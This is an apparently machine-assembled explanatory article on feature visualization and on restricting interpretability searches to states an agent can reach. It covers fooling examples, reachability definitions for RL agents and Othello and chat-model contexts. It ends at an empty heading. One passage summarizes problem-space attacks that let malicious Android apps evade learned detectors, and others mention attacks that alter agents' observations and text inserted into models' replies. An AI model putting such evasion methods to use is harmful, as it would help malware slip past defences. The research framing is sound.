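# Constraining interpretability inputs to states an agent can reach

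## How a search for revealing inputs leaves the world the agent lives in

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes. One standard method is to search for an input that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible, and to treat that input as a clue to what the part responds to. The method was developed on image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, but researchers also use it on agents, which choose actions in a game, a simulation or the physical world. With agents, the search tends to go wrong by returning inputs that the agent's world could never produce.

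In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent runs and jumps through a level, dodging enemies, buzzsaws and lava, to reach a coin at the end. Its network receives each frame as a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, and real frames have a lot of fixed structure. The character is always in the centre, two small squares in the top left corner show its horizontal and vertical speed in shades of grey, and coins never appear in the left half of the picture. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) started with an image of random noise and adjusted it to excite neurons in an intermediate layer of a CoinRun agent. They got "featureless clouds of color", with no character, platforms or speed squares. The same procedure works well on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

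### Gradient ascent on the input

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method, which goes by the name of activation maximization. Let $f(x)$ be the target score, the number that the search tries to raise when the network receives input $x$. It may be the activation of one neuron, the score of a class, or an agent's preference for some action. The search looks for

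$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

and usually does so by gradient ascent. Starting from a random image $x_0$, it repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size. The gradient gives, for every pixel, how much the score would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter, and each step nudges all the pixels at once in the direction that helps. Ordinary training uses the same machinery, except that training adjusts the network's weights, whereas here the weights stay frozen and the input changes. The search stops at a chosen score or after a chosen number of steps. Since $f$ generally has many peaks, nothing guarantees that the search finds the highest one.

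Researchers call the method feature visualization when they use it to explain the unit, and they no longer apply it only to single neurons. *SALVE* (2025), for instance, applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are directions in a model's activations that tend to respond to one recognizable pattern.

Researchers also look through real data for the inputs that excite a neuron most, but these inputs can be ambiguous. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that if a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the bird or the branch matters. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give this as the main reason to optimize inputs, because optimization separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. The same ambiguity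 arises in CoinRun, where coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so recorded frames will tend to show them together. A search that is free to change any pixel can draw the coin without the wall, and if the neuron ignores walls, no gradient pushes the search to add one.

A search with enough freedom to separate the coin from its wall can also generate inputs containing things that appear in no level.

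### Why the free search drifts

Counting gives a rough idea of how much of the input space lies outside an agent's world. The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, is a common testbed for agents. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) reports that one screen has 160 by 210 pixels with 7 bits each, or 235,200 bits, while the console's working memory holds 1,024 bits. The game code on the cartridge does not change during play. So, leaving aside the processor's registers, which add comparatively little, a game can show at most about $2^{1024}$ different screens out of $2^{235200}$ possible pixel arrays, or fewer than one in $10^{70000}$. Many of those memory settings also never arise in play, so which states to count as reachable is a separate question.

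Photographs have no such exact bound, but natural images also form a very small and smoothly varying part of all the ways to fill in the pixels. Researchers call the thin region of input space where real data lie the data manifold, and an input outside it off-manifold. A manifold is a surface that can curve through a space of many dimensions, but only a few coordinates are needed to describe a position on it.

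*Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves a theorem in this direction for agents that learn by gradient steps in deterministic environments with continuous states and actions. Under certain conditions, the states such an agent locally attains lie on a manifold whose dimension grows at most linearly with the number of action dimensions, regardless of how many numbers describe the full state. The proof covers an idealized policy, a very wide two-layer network, but estimates of dimension in four simulated control tasks agreed with the bound. So an agent with a handful of joints may have a state description with far more entries than its experience has degrees of freedom.

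A large empty space is a problem because the network gives high scores in parts of it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave the classic demonstration in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They took two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for the thousand categories of ImageNet, and evolved images to raise the classifiers' confidence. Their algorithm changed an image at random, kept the result if it beat the best image so far for any category, and repeated. On digits, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognizable static that the network labelled as a particular digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

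The ImageNet network was harder to fool with random changes to single pixels. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across categories was 21.59%, although images for 45 categories still reached 99%. An encoding that favours symmetry and repetition raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 generations, and gradient ascent on the pixels also found mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence. Researchers now call such inputs fooling examples. Not all of them are arbitrary, since the image evolved for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish. The search had found features that distinguish the category but had not combined them into a recognizable animal.

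Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding fooling images to the training data as a separate class. With ImageNet, this reduced the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. With digits, fifteen rounds of retraining did not help, and the evolutionary search still produced new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. The tendency persists in newer networks. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that optimizing images for a concept direction without further precautions often yields high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a network's answer.

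Their explanation starts from what a classifier learns. Training teaches it to estimate $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, which only requires drawing boundaries between the classes. The classifier assigns everything on one side of a boundary to one class, including large regions with no training examples, and it can label a point deep inside such a region very confidently. A model that also estimated $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself, could lower its confidence when the image was improbable. They left that test for later because generative models in 2014 could not yet handle data as varied as ImageNet.

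Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned part of this picture into a proof. A ReLU network, one whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, cuts its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant inside each. Take an input $x$ and scale it up to $\alpha x$. Beyond some $\alpha$ the point stays in a single region for good, and there the score of class $k$ is $g_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + b_k$. The gap between two classes is then

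$$g_k(\alpha x) - g_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (b_k - b_j)$$

which grows without limit unless the slopes happen to tie. As the gap grows, the confidence in the leading class tends to 100%. This holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded. Still, it shows that nothing in the architecture lowers confidence as an input moves away from the data. Ordinary training does not lower it either, since the usual loss adds up errors only on the training examples. The network's outputs for all other inputs are a by-product of fitting those examples. Nothing keeps a search that follows the gradient out of the regions far from the data, and it usually ends up there because they are so much larger than the data manifold.

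This problem may be worse for agents than for classifiers. Hilton and colleagues think CoinRun requires so little visual ability that a network can rely on shortcuts, such as small configurations of pixels that identify an object. These shortcuts work well on the narrow range of frames the game produces but behave unpredictably on other inputs. This explanation is their best guess, and they did not confirm it. Retraining the agent on a version of the game with more varied sprites did not noticeably improve the visualizations.

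### What changes when the network acts

The standard description of an agent's situation is a decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, which is everything that affects what can happen next. The agent receives an observation, takes an action, and may receive a reward. A transition rule, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy, with later rewards usually counting for less.

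In CoinRun, the observation is the 64-by-64 frame, while the state also includes whatever is off-screen or hidden behind another object. In one failure that Hilton and colleagues traced, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and briefly hid it. The agent, which had no memory of earlier frames, drifted too far to the right in mid-air and hit the saw. The policy gives a probability for each of nine actions. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the value estimate amounts to the probability of finishing the level, discounted slightly for each step it takes.

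A classifier doesn't need this vocabulary, because it takes one picture and returns one answer, which has no effect on which picture comes next. An agent's inputs come in sequences, and many agents carry a memory from one step to the next, so a single image may explain little about what they do. Hilton and colleagues chose a network without memory to avoid having to visualize several frames at once. For an agent with memory, the search has to be for a whole history of observations. Every frame in that history could look realistic while the history as a whole is impossible, for example because a wall vanishes between one frame and the next.

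The agent's own actions also help determine those later frames. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft article on interpreting such agents, gives the example of an agent that presses a light switch. The light comes on, and the agent's visual neurons respond. The action caused this response through the room, so no connection inside the network runs from one to the other. An agent can also use its surroundings as a memory, by leaving something there to observe later. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, note that unrealistic sequences destroy this kind of memory. A search that sets each frame freely therefore removes part of the mechanism under study.

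Using gradients makes the search harder, because ordinary game code does not supply the derivative of the next state with respect to the action. A researcher would need that derivative to trace how something in an early frame leads a neuron to fire ten steps later. Part of the influence runs through the agent's memory, where derivatives are available, but the rest runs through actions that changed the world and so changed the later frames. In CoinRun the actions are also discrete, so they cannot be varied by small amounts. A researcher can still ignore the environment and optimize single frames, but Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that on Atari agents this produced images far from any valid game state.

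Simple remedies, such as blurring the image as the search proceeds or choosing among recorded frames, solve part of the problem. Researchers can also use three main families of constraint. One is to train a generator, a network that turns a short vector of numbers into a realistic input, and to search over those vectors, as Rupprecht and colleagues did with 100 numbers per frame. Another is to weight the search by a generative prior, a learned estimate of how probable each input is. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for a vision model using a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The third is to search over actions, start conditions or chance events instead of inputs, and to compute the frames that follow with a simulator such as the Atari emulator of Bellemare and colleagues.

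## Deciding which states count as reachable

A generator, a learned prior and a simulator each restrict the search to a set of inputs, and the researcher has to choose that set before choosing the tool. "Only things the agent could see" is too vague a rule, because it leaves unclear whether to include what an agent that always turns left would have seen if it had turned right, or a level that never came up in training but might come up after release.

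Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote definitions for a related purpose, testing how agents cope with unfamiliar situations. They start from a set of permitted start states, the agent's policy $\pi$ and a small probability threshold $\alpha$, and sort the set $S$ of all states as follows:

$$S_{\text{on}} = \{s : \Pr(\text{visit } s \mid \pi) > \alpha\}$$
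$$S_{\text{reachable}} = \{s : \Pr(\text{visit } s \mid \pi') > \alpha \text{ for some policy } \pi'\}$$
$$S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on}}, \qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$$

On-policy states are those the agent visits when it acts as trained. Off-policy states are those it could visit only under a different policy. Unreachable states are those that no policy can reach. Each reachable state may need a different policy $\pi'$, so no single agent has to visit them all.

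Their example is a grid in which the agent starts from a fixed square and every move takes it one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. The agent can never reach the upper left corner. The corner is still a valid state, because if an experimenter placed the agent there, the rules would still apply and it could walk to the goal and collect the reward.

The set $S$ contains only states for which the transition rule is defined, so most arrays of pixels are not in it. These arrays form a fourth class of input that the partition leaves out. The clouds of colour that free search produced for CoinRun belong to this class. Which inputs fall into it depends on how broadly the researcher defines the environment. A frame from the game Breakout is not a state of the maze game Amidar, but it is a state if the environment is "all Atari games".

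Suppose a level generator makes ten independent fifty-fifty choices. Each of the 1,024 possible layouts then has a probability just under 0.001, so a threshold of $\alpha = 0.001$ excludes them all, even though one occurs every time. Setting $\alpha$ to zero fixes this but includes every state with a nonzero probability, even one that requires a long series of unlikely events. In a large environment, it makes more sense to apply the threshold to a property of states, such as "a coin in the left half of the frame", than to each state separately.

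### A key and a door

In a very small example environment, an agent starts in front of a shut door without a key. Let $k$ be 1 if the agent has the key and $d$ be 1 if the door is open. The agent needs the key to open the door, and keeps the key once it has it. One neuron in the agent's network has activation $a = 2d - k$.

| State $(k, d)$ | Situation | Share of the agent's time | Activation $a$ |
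|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no key, door shut | 60% | 0 |
| (1, 0) | key, door shut | 30% | −1 |
| (1, 1) | key, door open | 10% | 1 |
| (0, 1) | no key, door open | never | 2 |

The gradient of $a$ is constant and points toward higher $d$ and lower $k$, so a free search over the four combinations ends at (0, 1), which suggests that the neuron detects an open door without a key. If the search may also use values other than 0 and 1, it can return inputs that correspond to no state, such as $k = -3$ and $d = 5$, which give an activation of 13. A search over reachable states returns (1, 1), the open door, with an activation of 1.

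The free search is right about the formula, since the neuron would score 2 at (0, 1). But another neuron, $b = k(2d - 1)$, gives the same values as $a$ on the three reachable states (0, −1 and 1) and gives 0 on the impossible one. No observation of the agent at work could distinguish the two neurons. The value of $a$ at (0, 1) therefore reflects the network's weights but has no bearing on what the agent does in this environment.

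If $\alpha$ refers to shares of time, all three possible states are on-policy for this agent at any threshold below 10%. Witty and colleagues instead use the chance of visiting a state, which would be 100% for (1, 1) if the agent opened the door in every episode. For a second agent that picks up the key and then wanders about, (1, 1) would be reachable but off-policy.

### Reachable where, by whom and from what start

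Whether (0, 1) is impossible depends on the environment. Suppose the agent is deployed in a building where a caretaker sometimes leaves the door open. Episodes can now begin at (0, 1), so the neuron's activation of 2 may matter. This changes only the permitted starting states. If the agent could drop its key, the transition rule itself would change, which Witty and colleagues treat as a separate problem of transfer to a new task. Researchers should use the training environment to explain what training shaped, but they need the deployment environment, which they often know only roughly, to predict behaviour after release.

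The next choice is whether to count only the states this agent's policy reaches or the states any policy could reach. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, discuss this choice for explanations such as "had the situation been different in this way, the agent would have acted otherwise". These explanations should describe realistic situations, but agents have no fixed training set to define what is realistic. They write that the most straightforward substitute is to run the agent and record the states it visits. However, they point out that recordings of an agent pursuing goal A are unlikely to include a situation in which it pursues goal B, which may be the situation the explanation needs.

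To find off-policy states, those outside the agent's own path, a researcher can make the agent take some random actions, let a person play for a while, or start the agent in a game that another agent has partly played. Witty and colleagues used all three methods. These methods can't show that a state is unreachable, because some untried policy might reach it. Showing that a state is unreachable requires an argument from the rules, as with the key, or an exhaustive search.

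Reachability also depends on the starting point. Gajcin and Dusparic took a chess position and used an existing method to find a similar one in which a particular move would be best. Only a few pieces were placed differently, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one position to the other. In the key-and-door world, every episode starts at (0, 0), but the agent can't return there from (1, 0). So even an ordinary state can be useless as advice on what to do next if the agent can't reach it from its current state.

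For an agent with memory, the set has to consist of whole histories. It would exclude the history (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0), for instance, because the agent never loses the key. Many agents without memory need the same check over a few frames, since their input is a stack of recent frames. The Atari agents of Witty and colleagues received the current frame and the three before it, so four frames that are each plausible could still form an impossible input.

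The condition for a history to be realizable follows from the decision process. Let $O(o \mid s)$ be the probability that state $s$ produces observation $o$. The observations $o_0, \dots, o_T$ and actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$ are consistent if there is some sequence of states, beginning at a permitted start, for which

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T} O(o_t \mid s_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) > 0.$$

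For a history to be on-policy, the agent must also have been likely to choose each of those actions given what it had observed so far. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022), which studies attackers that alter an agent's observations, sets a stricter standard. The whole distribution of observation sequences must stay close to that of the undisturbed environment, so even possible histories must not appear too often.

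Finally, other agents can affect which states are reachable. If someone else has a key and opens the door, our agent can reach (0, 1) without breaking any rule. A researcher can treat the other agents' usual behavior as part of the transition rule, which excludes anything they don't normally do, or allow them any legal move. In Amidar the enemies follow a fixed schedule, so a state with an enemy a few steps ahead of schedule is unreachable. If the enemies chose their own moves, the same state might be common.

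### Inputs that must exist as real objects

Computer security has a similar problem. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) studied programs that detect malicious Android apps. Each detector receives a list of numbers that records which permissions, web addresses and components an app contains. An attacker can use a gradient to work out how to change the list so that a malicious app looks harmless, but the attacker needs an app that runs, and in general no procedure can turn the changed list back into one. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Interpretability researchers face it when a search returns a frame and they must find a game that would display it.

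Pierazzi and colleagues require four things of an attack. The attacker must be able to make the change with the available transformations, which in their attack meant adding code but never removing any. The changed object must keep the relevant semantics, so malware must still do harm. It must look plausible to a person inspecting it. It must also survive preprocessing, such as a tool that removes unused code.

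For an agent, the available transformations are actions, start conditions and perhaps other players' moves. Preprocessing is any change made to a frame before the network receives it, such as shrinking it or removing the colour. Preserved semantics matter when the question concerns a particular situation, such as what would have to change in this level for the agent to jump. A search for the input that most activates a neuron has no original object whose meaning must be preserved. Plausibility is the weakest of the four conditions for deciding whether a state is reachable, because a person can easily accept a frame that the game would never show.

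Meeting these conditions usually changes more than the attacker intended. Adding a call to some system function means also supplying valid parameters and importing the code it depends on, and each addition may alter the detector's list. If $x$ is the original list and $\delta^*$ the change that the gradient recommends, the real object ends up at

$$x + \delta^* + \eta$$

where $\eta$ stands for these side effects. In the key-and-door world, start from (0, 0) and ask for the door to be open, so $\delta^* = (0, 1)$. The agent can only open it by fetching the key, which adds $\eta = (1, 0)$. The result is (1, 1), and the activation is 1 instead of 2.

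Pierazzi and colleagues also prove two conditions for such attacks to exist. One is that a real object can fool the detector only if some permitted change to the numbers would fool it. Free search can therefore provide an upper bound in interpretability. If the neuron $a$ does not exceed 2 for any combination of $k$ and $d$, it does not exceed 2 in any reachable state. However, the bound is reliable only if the search finds the true maximum, which gradient ascent may miss.

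The other condition is sufficient. A real attack exists if some permitted change to the numbers would work and the attacker can make any permitted change exactly. Someone who can edit an image file pixel by pixel is roughly in this position. So an attacker who controls an agent's camera feed can input even static, whereas a player who can only move around in the game can reach only the game's states. The search can still succeed under constraints. In the paper's experiments, an automated method produced thousands of working apps that evaded the detector, taking a few minutes each on average.

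### Matching the set to the question

On-policy states, preferably weighted by how often they occur, are the right set for studying what a neuron does during the agent's normal behavior. For the key-and-door neuron, the answer then includes the 60% of the time spent at (0, 0), even though nothing striking happens there.

Studying what would happen if the agent departed from its policy, or if a person took control and then returned it, requires reachable off-policy states. An audit against a hostile opponent should cover the states that any legal move by that opponent could produce, and may involve histories the agent has never encountered. Explanations meant as advice require states reachable from the current one.

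Valid but unreachable states can test whether the agent has learned a general rule or only a habit that works on its usual path. Witty and colleagues built such states for this purpose and found that small valid changes to Amidar ruined a trained agent's play. Any input is allowed when studying what function the network computes, regardless of where it is used. The state (0, 1) is then the most informative of the four because it separates $a$ from $b$.

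A mismatch between the set of states and the question can produce a wrong answer. For example, "The neuron responds most to an open door without a key" is true as an answer to the question about the function but wrong as an answer to the question about the agent's work, and readers can't tell from the sentence which question was meant.

### Contexts for a language model

A language model's input is its context, which is all the text it has received and written so far. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained such a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board, and found that its activations encoded the position. They then edited the activations to change one square and checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board, using 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. After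 the edit, the predictions contained on average 0.12 errors per reachable position and 0.06 per unreachable one, compared with about 2.6 without the edit. The unreachable boards are valid states because the rules still determine the next legal moves. But no legal list of moves leads to them, so the researchers could present them to the model only by editing its activations.

A model's own output can also break the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of illegal Othello move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without flanking any of the opponent's discs, and playing a move that would be legal only on the opponent's turn. The model it examines gives illegal moves a combined probability of up to about 7%, with higher probabilities later in the game. If nobody checks the moves, some of the histories the model produces are impossible in Othello.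 These histories are still on-policy, because the model's real environment is the program that feeds its moves back to it.

Chat models accept almost any text, so reachability rules out much less for them than it does in a game, but it does rule out some inputs. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) define unreachable tokens as those that a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text, never produces. They test a token by turning it into text, splitting that text again and checking whether the same token comes back. Over 200 tokens failed this test in the tokenizer of OLMo, an open model, all of them combinations of spaces and line breaks. Preprocessing may also block special tokens, such as those that mark where an input begins. A search over token numbers can use all of these tokens even though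 a person typing cannot enter them. Land and Bartolo also found tokens that anyone can type but that hardly appeared in training, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. These count as reachable, like a remote part of a game map that the agent could visit.

The question of which states are reachable also arises for searches and experiments on a model's internal activations. Steering, for example, adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the steered activations. This result is weaker than it sounds, because prompts are countable and activations vary continuously, so nearly every point in activation space has no exactly matching prompt. Their experiments on three models are more telling, because attempts to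 recover a matching prompt yielded activations that were still far from the steered ones.

Which histories can occur also depends on the software around the model. According to Anthropic's *working with messages*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, a developer can send a conversation containing earlier replies that Claude never wrote. Newer models restrict this in part. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that their recorded reasoning is tied to everything that came before it, so if a developer edits an earlier message and sends the reasoning back, the system may reject the request or drop the reasoning. Two models released on November 9, 2026 enforce this check for every account, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Developers can still edit the history if they leave out the reasoning that followed the edit, so the check rules out only certain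 combinations of reasoning and history, and invented conversations remain possible.

An invented conversation is reachable but usually off-policy, and models react to the difference. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read answers to the same prompts. Each model predicted the next words more confidently when it had written the answer itself than when another model had. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' replies. Some models could recognize the text as foreign when asked, and models often drifted back to their usual answer without mentioning it. To learn how a model behaves in its own conversations, a researcher therefore has to let it write its own replies.

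## Starting with recorded states and simple penalties

The easiest way to restrict a search to states the agent can reach is to search only the inputs it has already received. A researcher runs the agent, logs the target score for every observation, and looks at the highest-scoring ones. Every logged observation is realizable, and also on-policy if the agent acted as trained. Saving the random seed and the actions as well lets the researcher replay the game and see what was off-screen or came earlier.

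Hilton and colleagues did this for CoinRun after free search had given them only clouds of colour. They sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play, combined the channels of an intermediate layer into 16 directions, and displayed the image patches that activated each direction most. Several directions clearly corresponded to visible features, such as coins, walls or the left edge of a box. Because CoinRun frames have a fixed layout, the team also looked for the strongest example at each position separately. They found that the coin direction also responded to the speed square in the top left corner when the square's shade meant that the agent was running right at full speed.

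### What the top of the list leaves out

A recording can miss rare states. The CoinRun agent fails about one level in 200. If levels are independent, a recording of $N$ levels contains no failures with probability $0.995^N$, which is 37% for 200 levels and 5% for 600. An event that never appears in $N$ independent episodes could plausibly have a per-episode probability as high as $3/N$. So a feature that responds to a rare hazard may look meaningless, or seem to respond to whatever in the recorded frames most resembles that hazard.

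The top examples can also mislead about common states. One CoinRun direction had buzzsaws in all its top examples, but Jacob Hilton later remarked that it often fires on platforms with no buzzsaw. He explained that the method picks the most extreme cases, so an object can appear in nearly all of them even if the feature gives it little weight. Suppose a feature scores 1.0 for a platform and an additional 0.1 for a buzzsaw. Platforms with buzzsaws then score 1.1, so if the recording has enough of them, they fill the whole top of the list. A reader would conclude that the feature detects buzzsaws, even though it gives them only a tenth of the weight it gives platforms.

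Looking further down the list helps because, in the example above, frames scoring around 1.0 would show bare platforms. *Feature Visualization* lists the ability to examine the whole range of activations as an advantage of real data. Sampling from every part of that range is better than keeping everything above a hard cut-off, which biases the sample.

A different remedy is to sort examples by how much a feature contributed to the output, rather than by its activation. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, point out that a strongly active feature may contribute little to the network's answer. Their method starts from one output, passes its score backwards through the layers to estimate each unit's contribution, and selects the examples in which a given unit contributed most. The same unit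 can therefore have different examples for different outputs. For an agent, one list would contain frames where a feature pushed towards jumping, and another would contain frames where it raised the value estimate.

Neither remedy helps if the recording is narrow. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events, and in novels they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Both annotators saw at least one pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists, compared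 with 14% of random sets of ten sentences. But random directions in the activations did as well, at 82%, so a coherent list is weak evidence that a neuron has one meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of the model's internal space. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. The equivalent for agents is to record states under several conditions, such as with different level generators, or with the random actions and human players that Witty and colleagues used to reach off-policy states.

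### Penalties written by hand

If the recording lacks the combination a researcher needs, for instance a coin without a wall, the search has to create it. The simplest way to do so without getting static is to subtract a penalty $R(x)$ that is large for unnatural images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[f(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much naturalness counts against the target score. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

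$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

This suppresses static but also penalizes real edges. That is a serious loss in a game like CoinRun, whose frames consist largely of small, sharply outlined objects.

Blurring has a similar effect. The researcher applies a slight blur $r$ at every step of the ascent:

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

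In effect, this penalises finer detail more heavily. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, reduces the damage. Nguyen and colleagues note that $r$ need not be differentiable, so it could in principle be any correction. For example, a researcher could redraw the CoinRun character in the centre after every step, but someone has to know each such rule and write it down.

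Random shifts work differently. Before each step the researcher moves the image by a few pixels, and sometimes rotates or rescales it, so that the search maximizes the average score over many transformations $\tau$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\tau(x))\big]$$

Shifting the image removes the advantage of patterns that work only at one exact alignment. This method assumes that a shift doesn't change what the image means, which is roughly true of photographs but not of CoinRun frames, where the squares that show speed have a fixed position. Hilton and colleagues tried larger and smaller shifts and, separately, a penalty meant to discourage extreme colours. The penalty shrank the areas of extreme colour, but neither change made the images more informative.

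The remaining methods use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). *Feature Visualization* adjusts the waves instead of the pixels and rescales them so that neither fine nor coarse waves have an advantage at the start. This changes which high-scoring image the search finds but not the score of any image, so an image of static that scored highly before still does.

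On newer networks the static came back. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that images optimized in this way for a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, had much more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of real images and lets the search change only the phases:

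$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of real images, and $r$ is now the fixed magnitudes. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so a search over phase alone can still change most of what matters to a viewer. The method has no $\lambda$ to tune, and it uses two transformations, random crops and added noise, instead of the dozen or so that earlier work needed.

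Other networks recognize the resulting images more often. When Fel and colleagues generated images for one transformer's classes, a separately trained ConvNeXt network assigned the intended class to 96% of them, compared with 52% for the earlier Fourier method. However, the more natural images had lower target scores. Removing the crops and the noise raised the average class score from about 5 to 11.7 but moved the images further from real ones. Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that showing a spurious feature may require leaving the natural spectrum.

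For an agent, a researcher could compute the average magnitudes from game frames instead of photographs, but the constraint would still be too loose. Shifting an image sideways so that it wraps around at the edges changes only its phases. So if an image satisfies MACO's constraint, so does a copy shifted by half a screen, with the character at the edge and the speed squares in the middle. The constraint also rules out almost every real frame, because it requires the magnitudes to match the average exactly.

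All these methods constrain texture but not which things may appear together. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the hand-written ones match only the local statistics of natural images, so a search for "bell pepper" may scatter pieces of pepper over the picture. In the key-and-door world, a clean drawing of an open door and an agent without the key would satisfy all of them.

### Do synthetic images help people predict a network?

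Researchers accepted these limits partly because they expected synthetic images to show more precisely what a unit responds to. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception V1, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The examples were either synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* or real photographs.

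In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people repeated the result, with no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Its participants also did better with photographs when they saw only one example, at 73% versus about 65% with synthetic images.

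Photographs had an advantage here because the test images were also photographs with extreme activations. Participants could succeed by recognizing a similar picture, without knowing which part of it mattered. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore used a test designed to favour synthetic images if they do separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. The researchers made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and placed a grey or coloured square on each, covering the region that mattered most to the unit in one copy and the region that mattered least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

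The study recruited 323 people online and gave each participant one type of example or none. Those with synthetic images were right about 68% of the time, those with photographs or other kinds of real examples 66% to 67%, and those with no examples 60%. The differences among the types of example were not significant. Choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible was right 63% of the time, so no type of example added much.

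In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the first kind of test to nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did for every network on which they compared the two. Participants scored around 80% with photographs, but their scores fell sharply when the test images had less extreme activations. They had learned to recognize a unit's extreme activations better than its ordinary ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain an agent's ordinary frames.

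These studies all tested image classifiers, mostly with the 2017 synthesis method. MACO did better than that method in a study of 174 people who judged covered photographs, and the older method's images gave no significant benefit over no images. But Fel and colleagues did not include a group that saw real photographs.

### Matching the statistics of real images

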